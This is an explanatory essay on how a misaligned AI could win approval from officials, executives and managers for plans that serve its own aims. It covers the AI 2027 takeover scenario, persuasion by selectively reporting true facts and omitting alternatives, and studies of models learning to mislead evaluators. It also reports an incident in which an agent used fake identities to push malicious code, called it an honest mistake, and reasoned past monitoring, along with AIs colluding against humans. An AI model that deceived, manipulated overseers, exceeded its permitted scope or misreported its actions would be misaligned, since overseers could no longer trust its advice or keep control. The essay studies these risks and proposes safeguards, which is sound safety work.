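In the scenario, OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging safety research. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. After a leak causes public outrage, the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Worried researchers ask the committee to pause Agent-4. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give up America's lead. The chief executive proposes extra safety training and monitoring as a compromise, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

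Here, people rather than Agent-4 argue its case, for reasons of their own. Two changed votes would have stopped Agent-4.

Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its goals. Agent-5 does try to influence the committee, but by this point that isn't hard. The members decided some time ago that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is still close behind. Agent-5 shows them that with more freedom it could, for example, run power plants more efficiently, develop profitable products and help the military. They grant it more autonomy and keep the monitoring system, which Agent-5 largely designed.

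China offers major concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most Americans favour negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop when it is winning, and the race continues. Cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress get direct access to Agent-5, and most of them talk to it for hours every day.

In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones where AI plans the factories and ordinary regulations don't apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs come for the high wages. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. Human authorities still have to approve high-level decisions, but they almost always accept what the AI recommends.

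The zones then spread easily around the world because the early investors have become trillionaires. In 2030 the AI that has replaced both countries' systems gets permission to build on land where people had lived, and a few months later it kills nearly everyone. A story like this can show that each decision would be understandable, but not that the whole sequence is likely.

### How much depends on persuasion?

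"AI 2027" says its scenario would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander says persuasion would speed things up, because an AI can use it before it has any factories, but he thinks events would go much the same way without it.

Alexander expects the first superintelligent systems to ask for money, factories and government support, and to get all three. Investors would want a share in a superintelligence. Factories would be affordable, since by 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined. The government would agree because of competition. In Alexander's illustration, full automation makes an economy grow by 50% a year and half-hearted automation by 25%. If two countries start out equal, the faster one gains on the other by a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2 each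 year, so after *n* years:

relative size = 1.2ⁿ

The faster economy would be twice as large in less than four years. Alexander calls a delay of more than a year or so "slow-motion national suicide".

Alexander compares the transition to Willow Run, a factory that the US government asked Ford to build during the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber every hour. In *AI 2027*, superintelligent systems make a similar change in about one year, and he admits he is sceptical of that speed.

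Competition would give a government a strong reason to automate quickly, but less reason to accept the version of automation that an AI prefers. Officials could automate quickly and still put people in charge of the zones, or use a weaker system that they had better reasons to trust. A misaligned AI would need to convince them that the drawbacks of such conditions outweighed the benefits.

Competition is a reason to hurry only if officials believe their rival won't slow down. In the story, China offers to slow down, and later the military gets its information about Chinese weapons from Agent-5. An AI that officials rely on for information about a rival can influence how much competition they think they face, so the two causes are hard to separate.

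Linch gives persuasion a larger role, calling superhuman manipulation a key capability in many of the earliest and most likely routes to an AI takeover. This disagreement is partly about definitions, because Alexander is discussing charisma, while Linch's definition also covers the selective use of true facts, which Agent-5 relies on when it advises officials.

### Who would have to agree?

An AI seeking approval could turn to four groups, who control different things and have different reasons to agree or refuse:

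| Audience | What they control | Why they might agree | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | Training, computing power, new models | Rivals are close behind | Safety staff and their own government |
| Officials | Land, permits, the military, treaties | Growth and national security | Slow adoption and political opponents |
| Evaluators | The verdict on whether a system is safe | The system helps produce and explain the evidence | Expertise, and suspicion as part of the job |
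| The public | Votes and spending | Cheaper goods and useful assistants | Fear of losing jobs or control |

An AI seeking approval for its plans would probably try to persuade company leaders first. Anthropic expects the earliest serious opportunities for sabotage to arise inside AI companies, where a system could influence how its successors are trained and what evidence people use to judge their safety. Most leaders of these companies entered the field expecting AI to turn out well, and people tend to judge their own creations kindly. But these leaders also understand the technology better than most officials do, and they employ people to look for problems.

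If progress is very fast, Alexander thinks there will be no time for a public campaign or legislation, and safety will depend on a few company insiders. In *AI 2027*, public anger does lead to the Oversight Committee, but most voters want negotiations with China, and the race goes on without their agreement.

Evaluators are probably the hardest group to convince, but an AI may not need to convince them. In the scenario, Agent-4 explains its research to the safety team in needlessly confusing ways, and the team becomes more suspicious, but the company's leaders ignore the team's memos. Evaluators can stop an AI's plan only if the people with authority treat their verdict as binding.

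Anthropic gave two reasons why AI models might be unable to influence officials. Governments are usually slow to adopt new technology, and AI models did not have a reputation for being highly reliable. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* cites signs of faster adoption. In January 2026, for example, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that xAI's Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Access to a chatbot on the network still falls far short of the Secretary relying on it for advice. But Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its assessment if a major government came to depend on a language model for high-stakes decisions.

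### The adviser people already consult

Tadepalli's article on political persuasion is subtitled "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". Getting people to listen is a serious obstacle for a campaign that texts strangers, but not for an AI adviser. An official who asks an AI whether to approve a factory has already decided to listen, and will probably ask a follow-up question. The adviser also has to convince far fewer people. At 2026 reply rates, a campaign that texts 1.1 million voters might influence about 160 of them, while two votes would have changed the committee's decision in *AI 2027*.

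Trust could also help an AI win approval. *Risks from AI persuasion* gives an evolutionary argument that people are hard for an "untrusted party" to manipulate, but a useful adviser stops being untrusted. *Powerful misaligned AIs* imagines a busy politician whose AI has given surprising but correct advice many times. The politician once ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Then the AI reports that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining the politician. A think tank's report and a colleague's remarks seem to confirm this, but both trace back to the AI in some way. The politician has no reason to doubt this claim more than the earlier ones.

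The post describes a bad case, in which an AI like this is already trying hard to persuade people of false things and nobody has taken precautions. It predicts that the AI could get most people to accept something slightly outside the range of normal opinion, but not that 1 + 1 = 3.

A long record of good advice does show that an AI is competent. How much it shows about the AI's aims depends on how a misaligned AI would have behaved:

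new odds of misalignment = old odds × P(record if misaligned) ÷ P(record if aligned)

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI is misaligned, and the AI then gives 99 good recommendations in a row. If an aligned AI would always give good recommendations, and a misaligned one had a 2% chance of giving a bad one each time, the misaligned AI would have only a 14% chance of giving 99 good ones in a row. The official should then lower the estimate from 10% to about 1.5%. But if a misaligned AI would also behave perfectly until something important came up, both kinds of AI would produce the same record, and the estimate should stay at 10%. In another ending of *AI 2027*, a superintelligence that is aligned with the committee also gives it extremely good advice, so the members could not tell from the advice whether their AI was aligned.

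The adviser may not have to lie, either. *Powerful misaligned AIs* suggests that highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest may often be enough. Suppose there are ten facts in favour of a plan and ten against, each of which should double or halve the odds that the plan is good. Someone who knows all twenty should think the plan is equally likely to be good or bad. If the adviser reports eight of the facts in favour and two of those against, the odds become 2⁸ ÷ 2² = 64 to 1, and a listener who takes this for a fair summary will be 98% confident that the plan is good. A listener who knew how the adviser had chosen the facts would not be fooled, but people ask for a summary because they don't have time to look at everything.

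This is still mostly theory. The experiments Hackenburg led tested whether AI can change strangers' views on policy, and no similar experiment has tested officials with an AI adviser. There is also some evidence that an AI's influence does not grow over time. When AI and paid human persuaders tried to steer quiz-takers' answers, the AI's advantage shrank over repeated interactions. The quiz-takers may have learned that the AI was sometimes wrong, which someone with a consistently good adviser would not learn.

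### Working through a person

An AI could also gain power by helping a person get it. People have taken control of countries before, sometimes from a very weak position, so an AI that chose the right person could use methods that have worked before. To rely less on luck, it could support several ambitious people and concentrate on those who made progress. They might accept its help because they were ambitious, agreed with it, or had become attached to it.

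Winning approval for its own plans would take an AI less skill than it seems. A few talented people who would not otherwise have cooperated might rally around an AI merely because they liked it, then promote its interests on their own initiative.

The head of an AI company may not be the ideal proxy, despite having computing power, hundreds of millions of users and access to politicians. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a forum post by nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Most of that estimated risk involves a head of government, while routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for just 8 percentage points. The main reason is that a government would probably notice if a company in its own country were gaining too much power, and could intervene.

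These figures are largely guesses. They also assume that AI does what the people in charge of it intend, so they do not measure the risk from an AI with its own aims. But a government would be just as able to stop a company whose leader was acting for an AI, so a misaligned AI would gain more from a president's trust than from a chief executive's.

Human proxies are also unreliable. Even dictators depend on armies, officials and an economy, and rivals resist anyone who gains power quickly. Someone who reaches high office with an AI's help may also decide they no longer need it, leaving the AI to deal with a powerful person who does not share its goals.

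### Taking permission back

The manager can cancel automatic payments in a minute. Most approvals an AI might ask for are just as easy to reverse, and a plan that needs many separate approvals gives people many chances to notice and refuse. The fifth premise therefore holds for only a few decisions.

Permission to design a successor may be the clearest example of an approval that is hard to reverse, because a flaw could persist in every later system and nobody may be able to find it. Approval for robot factories is also hard to reverse, because people would lose jobs and money if the factories closed. In Alexander's illustration, a country that stopped for a year would fall behind by a sixth, and its leaders would know this when deciding whether to stop.

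People can also come to depend on the adviser. In *AI 2027*, losing access to Agent-5 would feel to officials like working without a laptop and being "abandoned by your best friend". *AI 2027* places the last plausible chance for people to keep control in December 2027, before the first economic zone exists. After that, the authorities still have the formal right to withdraw every permission, but they don't use it because few of them see a problem and everything seems to be going well.

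### Biased human advisers

Governments already take advice from experts with agendas. Specialists tend to exaggerate the threats they study, and some favour one political party. Their biased advice has caused bad decisions without destroying any democracy, so perhaps AI advisers would be no worse.

The comparison is reassuring as long as AI advisers are as varied as human ones. If ten experts have unrelated biases, the bias in their average advice is typically about a third of one expert's (1 ÷ √10). Ten copies of the same model share one bias, so averaging their advice doesn't reduce it. A human specialist advises a few people on one subject, while other specialists object and the officials do most of the thinking. A single AI model could advise thousands of officials on every subject, and also write the summaries in which they read the objections.

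A sceptic can answer that this is no longer about persuasion. If officials follow the AI because they can't keep up with events on their own, they will defer to it however persuasive its arguments are. That seems right, and it means an AI with only moderate persuasive skill could still have great influence. It also means the danger is small until AI advice is so much better than human advice that officials feel unable to do without it.

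Developers will probably also restrict what their models say on the most important questions, such as whether the models are misaligned. How much this helps depends on whether training can control what a model says about itself.

### Rival AIs

If several companies sell AI advisers, one adviser might expose what another has hidden. It would need a reason to report the problem, someone would have to give it the relevant information, and the official would have to believe it. But the manager's firm may give only one system access to its accounts, and then no rival could detect the fraudulent bills.

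In *AI 2027*, a Chinese AI is the only one that understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. It makes a deal with Agent-5 against the humans instead of warning them. Two AIs with different goals might not make such a deal, because each would have reason to fear betrayal, and the weaker one might gain more from the gratitude of the people it warned than from its partner's promises. An AI that was truly on the official's side would give the warning without needing that incentive.

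*Powerful misaligned AIs* leaves open how an official would react to two advisers who contradict each other. The official might become suspicious of both, pick a favourite, or treat the dispute as an ordinary mistake. People who distrust their AI also work more slowly, so they may lose out to those who trust theirs. This pressure exists in business and politics, but people who trust bad advice can lose too. A warning can also be useful without settling the matter. In the experiment on eating habits, people were harder to persuade when a second AI merely kept disagreeing with the first.

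Binder suggests a "guardian-angel AI" that would compare offers on a person's behalf. Even this AI would find omissions harder to catch than lies. It could check whether a statement is false, but to notice what a true account leaves out, it would have to know nearly as much as the adviser who wrote it.

### An AI that still needs people

An AI that could persuade anyone but could not run a power station or make its own chips would still depend on people, who could change their minds. How it would use its influence is unclear. The result might be much the same as if a chief executive had persuaded everyone to live by a particular set of values.

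The usual reply is that the AI would work to end its dependence on humans. It would convince people that alignment had been solved, encourage them to build robots as fast as possible, and wait. This would not look suspicious, because people would want to build robots quickly if alignment really had been solved.

The objection still has some force, because the AI might have to wait a long time. In *AI 2027* the wait lasts about two years because of the very fast automation that Alexander doubts. If it lasted twenty, people would have far more opportunities to discover the AI's aims, and better models might replace the AI before it was ready. Influence would be useful to the AI during that time, but the AI could lose it.

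Persuasion could also do great harm without any takeover. Linch worries that an AI could lead people to believe false things just when they need good judgment to manage the arrival of more powerful systems. It could also lock in preferences that people would have given up after more thought.

### A good plan, argued truthfully

A case is hardest to judge when the plan is good and every argument for it is true, but the AI chose the plan and the arguments to serve its own goals. Suppose the bill-paying system now tells the manager about the three fraudulent bills and includes their cost in its estimate. Paying small bills automatically would still save the firm £5,000 a year. The system favours this plan because it would give the system more freedom to act. It does not mention that the firm could save £4,500 by having a second employee sign bills when the manager is away.

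Human signatures also protect the firm against the system itself. If there is a 5% chance each year that an unsupervised system will make some unusual payment that costs £40,000, keeping a human check is worth 0.05 × £40,000 = £2,000 a year:

| | Saving | Value of the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | £0 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Automatic payment | £5,000 | £0 | £5,000 |
| Second signatory | £4,500 | £2,000 | £6,500 |

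The manager who approves automatic payment makes the firm £3,000 better off, and a neutral auditor who compared that plan with the present arrangement would approve it too. But the firm ends up £1,500 worse off than it would have been with the plan the system left out.

Simon also defines persuasion as offering reasons that people can inspect. The manager can inspect every reason the system gave, but not the decision to present one plan instead of two. The missing plan would have changed the choice, so the manager could fairly feel tricked. This counts as manipulation even though every statement was true.

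Suppose an AI system shows a manager one plan and leaves out a second that would have changed the manager's choice. The manager can inspect every reason the system gave, but not its decision to leave out the second plan. The manager could fairly feel tricked, and this counts as manipulation even though every statement was true.

If the check were instead worth only £300 a year, automatic payment would be the best of the three plans, and a manager who knew about all of them would still choose it. The system would have cost the firm nothing, but the manager still wouldn't know that it had a stake in the decision. An employee who asks for more responsibility also has a stake, but nobody minds because everyone can see it and allow for it. If the system had disclosed its interest and listed the alternatives, this would have been ordinary persuasion, even though the manager chose the plan that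 served the system's interest.

An AI's motives for proposing a plan don't change how much the plan saves the firm, so it would be a mistake to reject a good plan just because the AI favours it. But its motives do affect how it will use the freedom the plan gives it and what it will propose next. Suppose the AI finds 100 ways to improve the firm, half of which would give it more freedom, and proposes only those 50. The manager could be right to approve each one and still end up giving the AI far more control than they would have agreed to all at once.

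As with the deals that Binder describes, each step makes sense alone, but together they make the AI too powerful. Checking each proposal carefully would not reveal the problem, because no single proposal is flawed. To find it, the manager would need to know about the 50 improvements that the system never proposed.

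## Have AI systems already sought or gained support for themselves?

Nobody has publicly documented a real case in which an AI with its own aims persuaded people to approve a plan that served those aims, as happens in *AI 2027*. But people have campaigned to keep an AI model running, chatbots have given advice that favours AI, and one model has pressured a stranger to accept its code. These cases have different causes. People may support an AI that never sought support, training may teach a model to influence people without anyone intending it, and a model may deliberately pressure someone because that would help it finish a task.

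### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, but brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested. Some people had become attached to the model and its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in Fortune that critics had found one version almost sycophantic.

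In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all. The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset" in its *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026). OpenAI still removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, but developers could keep using it in their own software, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

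The first protest kept GPT-4o available for about six more months, and the second failed. By then, only 0.1% of users chose the model on any given day, or 100,000 people for every 100 million users, though people without a subscription could not have chosen it. We don't know how many of those daily users were attached to the model or joined the campaign.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that GPT-4o aimed to stay in service or urged anyone to protest. Some users had practical reasons to want it back. OpenAI (2026) says subscribers asked for more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas elsewhere. Customers also protest the loss of products that have no aims, as in 1985, when Coca-Cola brought back its original recipe after complaints from people who missed it.

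GPT-4o's agreeable manner was enough to win it some determined defenders, and their campaign is good evidence that users' attachment to an AI can influence a company's decision about it. The campaign is not yet good evidence that an AI can organise that attachment. Researchers could help settle this by checking conversation logs to see whether GPT-4o raised the subject of its retirement itself or only discussed it with users who had.

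### People who post for AI personas

Some users have spread a chatbot's persona to other people. A persona is a character that a chatbot plays, often with its own name and beliefs. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 LessWrong post by Lopez, described users who had formed intense attachments to such personas. These users published the personas' messages, along with texts that could bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez called these texts "seeds" and "spores".

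CivAI's *Parasitic AI* also describes people posting on behalf of AIs, whom a CivAI writer found by looking through at least hundreds of Reddit accounts. Here a chatbot probably did influence people, because they spent their own time promoting what it wrote. But they may have influenced the chatbot just as much. A user who keeps asking about hidden spiritual truths will probably get a character who claims to know some, and may then share those claims for the same reasons people share any other belief.

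A persona can spread like a parasite without having an aim. A chain letter, for example, has no aim but spreads because it includes an instruction to copy it. If users copy some personas more often than others, the most copied ones will become common even if no model is trying to promote them. The follow-up post *Persona Parasitology* asks what else the comparison with parasites predicts. This question is useful because a vivid name can make a loose collection of cases look like a single phenomenon.

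The evidence is mostly public posts, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. People who were briefly fascinated by a persona and then lost interest probably left little trace. According to Lopez, the strongest predictors were heavy use of psychedelics or cannabis, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. To know whether these raise the risk, researchers would need to compare affected users with similar people who used the same chatbots and were not affected. nyxwrites' *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) praises the collection of cases but disputes two of Lopez's conclusions.

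Even a worried observer can end up helping an AI. At the top of the post, Lopez offered to archive the personas of readers who thought their relationship with an AI was unhealthy but still cared about it, and perhaps, with enough funding, to run those personas together in a community. No one had to deceive Lopez into offering this. Some people will help an AI because they think it might matter morally, and an AI with its own aims could appeal to that concern.

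### Advice that favours AI

A chatbot can also promote AI in general when people ask it for advice. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested this in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* with 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They first used 100 differently worded questions that did not mention AI, each asking for the five best investments, fields of study, careers or start-up ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. It was in nearly every list of start-ups and fields of study, but in only 41% of the investment lists.

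This isn't necessarily bias, because AI may have been among the best options. The questions also asked what was best or most promising "right now", which probably favours a fashionable subject. So the researchers turned to questions with known answers.

The models estimated salaries for 2,004 real jobs in US government records. Half of the jobs involved AI, and the other half matched them in occupation, industry, state, year and wage level. The models overestimated salaries for the AI jobs by 11.0% on average and for the others by 3.5%.

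In a further test, the researchers changed only the job title and kept the other details the same. An AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.17%. In the records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid just 2.66% more than the others, so the models exaggerated the difference by:

1.1017 ÷ 1.0266 − 1 ≈ 7.3%

A job that pays $100,000 under an ordinary title would pay about $102,700 under an AI title, judging from the records, but about $110,200 judging from the models' response to the title.

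In a third experiment, models estimated how many degrees and certificates college programmes awarded each year. Relative to the true numbers, their estimates were 28% higher for AI programmes than for similar programmes in other areas of computing. The gap was 15% among programmes with a record from the previous year, so part of the 28% may come from the models overestimating new programmes, which are probably more common in AI. The salary test is better evidence, particularly the part where only the title changed.

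All 11 models leaned towards AI in both the salary and the degree experiments. But much of their training text was the same, so the results are far from 11 independent confirmations.

There is no sign that this bias serves an aim of the model's. GPT-5.6 Terra gains nothing when someone overestimates a machine-learning engineer's salary, and the bias favours the whole AI industry, including the model's competitors. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest simpler causes: models learn from a lot of enthusiastic writing about AI, developers tell them they are AI assistants, and training on people's preferences may reward ambitious answers.

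The experiments had no human listeners, so they also don't show that anyone was persuaded. A bias of this size could still change a close decision. Suppose a firm can earn £100,000 from an AI project or £105,000 from retraining its staff. If its adviser overestimates the AI project's earnings by 7%, the firm will expect £107,000 from it and choose the less profitable option.

Models may also favour the work of other models. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) describes experiments in which language models chose between an option presented by a human and one presented by a model. Because the models' writing might simply have been better, the researchers also asked people to choose without knowing who had written what, and counted a preference as bias only where the models chose AI-written text more often than people did. If a manager uses one AI system to shortlist proposals, those written by another may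 have an advantage.

However, *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compares models' statements about algorithms and human experts with their choices between them, and finds that the two do not consistently favour the same side. A model with a stable aim of promoting AI would be expected to favour algorithms more reliably. These biases look more like separate habits picked up in training than a general loyalty to machines.

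### What models learn from feedback

Two studies from 2024 show how training can teach a model to influence people, as Barnes had warned. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval for their answers to reading questions and programming problems. Evaluators then had a few minutes to check each answer. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made evaluators more likely to accept wrong answers as correct, by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

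Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. Suppose evaluators accept 90% of correct answers, 60% of wrong answers that sound convincing, and 30% of wrong answers that don't. Training rewards correct answers most, but a model that can't find one can double its chance of approval by sounding convincing, even if it has no goal beyond approval.

Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, the models could learn to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A company that tested such a model on typical users might find nothing wrong. Because the researchers simulated the users and made some of them open to manipulation, the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour but not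 how often it does.

GPT-4o later showed that a widely used model could please people too much. It also shows why feedback is hard for a company to interpret, since a high rating can mean that a model helps people, flatters them, or both. The users who protested were reporting a real preference, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to respect it.

These models learned to win approval for their answers, not for plans, but the habit could carry over. A manager who asks an AI whether its trial run of paying bills succeeded is also evaluating the AI's work, and usually has only a few minutes to do it.

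### Pressure on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. An agent needs a maintainer's approval to get its code into a shared program. But outsiders can't tell from the published attack alone whether the agent chose to respond that way or someone told it to. Because the attack came after the rejection, it may also have been closer to retaliation than to persuasion.

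A case from July 2026 is easier to judge because investigators had full records of what the model did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the safeguards that developers use to block cyberattacks.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer into approving the code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that after an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence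 of real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

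This is much closer to the threat argument than attachment to GPT-4o is. The model needed a person's consent, worked out who could give it, and used deception to try to get it. AISI had not told it to deceive anyone. But it was trying to solve a puzzle AISI had set, and there is no evidence that it sought the maintainer's approval for any other reason.

The model did not persuade any human to approve its code, so the case is better evidence of its propensity to manipulate than of its ability. It had more success with other AI agents. Mythos 5 left public messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same puzzle, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. These later agents had the same task, so they had good reason to use whatever helped and may not have needed much persuading.

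The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, since they had internet access and no cyber safeguards. AISI had also given some runs faulty instructions that seemed to rule out every permitted solution. These conditions gave the model the opportunity and some reason to look for another solution. They explain less well why it kept deceiving a person who had already refused, and AISI saw similar behavior in some runs with correct instructions.

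### Did the model think the maintainer was real?

Mythos 5 may have believed it was in a simulated hacking exercise. It often described the maintainer as a simulated character, and tricking such a character is no more dishonest than bluffing in poker. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

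On long tasks, an AI agent periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

With about four additions about whom an attack would harm, Mythos 5 usually answered that it would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. Yet when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a "DO NOT ATTACK" section, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

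The model often gave poor reasons for saying the maintainer was simulated. For example, it noticed a file with instructions for an AI coding tool and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. But human programmers use such tools too, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid reasoning, all of which supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. Less capable Anthropic models made such errors less often, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

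Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of completing the task. The evidence makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely but doesn't rule it out. That evidence comes largely from the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not reflect what determined its actions. The replay was also a simulation, so the model would have been correct if it suspected that.

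Motivated reasoning could make an AI more persuasive to the people and systems that supervise it. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning justified what it did. A supervisor who reads that the target is simulated has to check whether it is. The model may mislead the supervisor without planning to, as the models in the 2024 study misled their evaluators.

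### How common is this behaviour?

To see whether Mythos 5 was unusual, the researchers built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had a cybersecurity task and could attack someone unrelated to it. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target:

| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
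| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

These rates measure attempted attacks rather than persuasion, though some attempts also involved fake identities or pressure on a reviewer. The scores also depend on both a model's ability to attack and its propensity to do so. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5's zero may partly reflect a lack of ability, and a similar but more capable model might score higher. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more such attacks by GPT-6 Astra than by earlier OpenAI models. But GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results were fabricated, so it may behave differently when it thinks its targets are real.

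Newer Anthropic models did much better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. The newer models considered that they might be in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would score zero here and could still mislead a manager.

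Serious cases seem to have been rare in Anthropic's own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts from the company's tests, training and other internal work. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and no others as severe. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which the models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access.

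The search first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that had them. This is a sensible way to find cyberattacks, but it could easily miss an AI that influenced a colleague, for example by leaving an option out of a recommendation. Doing that requires no internet access and doesn't look like an attack.

### Would anyone have noticed?

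There is no documented case of an AI winning approval for a plan of its own, but this is reassuring only if such a case would probably have been discovered. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that it has already happened. The lack of any report should lower that estimate to about 1% if such a case had a 90% chance of being discovered, but only to about 9% if it had a 10% chance.

Crude attempts are probably easy to notice. Mythos 5's unusual network traffic set off a security alert, and a stranger saw that its code was malicious. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the alert. A successful request inside a firm would leave fewer signs, because the AI would already have access to the decision-maker, who would have agreed to it. The manager who let an AI system pay the bills after hearing about only one of the plans would see the savings in the accounts and have no reason to report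 a problem.

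## What could limit AI persuasion of decision-makers?

Developers and lawmakers wrote most existing safeguards to stop people from using AI to manipulate other people. When an AI system recommends a plan that serves its own objectives, nobody is misusing it, so many of these safeguards don't apply. Firms and governments can also protect the decision itself by changing who argues, who checks the evidence and how long the decision takes. They can do this without knowing the AI's motives.

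### Developers' thresholds

In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning a level of ability at which a model needs extra protection. The current wording comes from version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still the newest edition in September 2026 according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings that Google has identified, and if this would probably add to harm on a severe scale. Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI.

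Google tests each new frontier model before its first outside release. It also sets an alert level below the threshold, to identify models that may reach the threshold before the next full assessment. A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards such as monitoring, user verification and training to refuse harmful requests, as well as stronger protection against theft. Google's own reviewers must then accept a written argument that the remaining risk is tolerable.

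The definition covers influence over many conversations, which most experiments don't, but it doesn't put a number on "substantial". In the 2026 experiments, AI persuaded 48% of the people who had opposed a policy to support it, and Google's reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether that is substantial. Google calls the threshold exploratory. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new edition an improvement, but objects that it still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

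A bigger gap is that Google classes manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by "threat actors" who use or steal a model. Two of its rules make sense for misuse but not for an AI with its own aims. Google requires the extra safeguards only for outside release, because a propagandist can't reach an internal model. But the company's own staff are the first people a model with its own aims could persuade. Google may also count a release as adding little risk if a competitor's equally capable model has weaker safeguards. A propagandist could use the competitor's model instead, but if Gemini gives an official slanted advice, the competitor's weaker safeguards are irrelevant.

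Google handles misaligned models separately. It watches for models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that it can't rule out their seriously undermining human control. Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the risk, including from high-risk internal use, and may add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. This approach is closer to the problem, but an adviser isn't getting around oversight when it openly argues for its plan to the overseer entitled to approve it, such as the manager in the bill-paying example.

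Other assessments divide the risks in a similar way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers manipulation under misuse and puts loss of control in a separate chapter. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) groups manipulation with weapons and cyberattacks as a "dual-use" capability. With this division, a company could test whether a model can manipulate people on request, and separately whether it tries to escape control, without testing whether it argues better for plans that benefit it. King (2026) says in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind will next study voice, images, video and models that act as agents. Those additions would make the tests more realistic but would not give the model a stake in the outcome.

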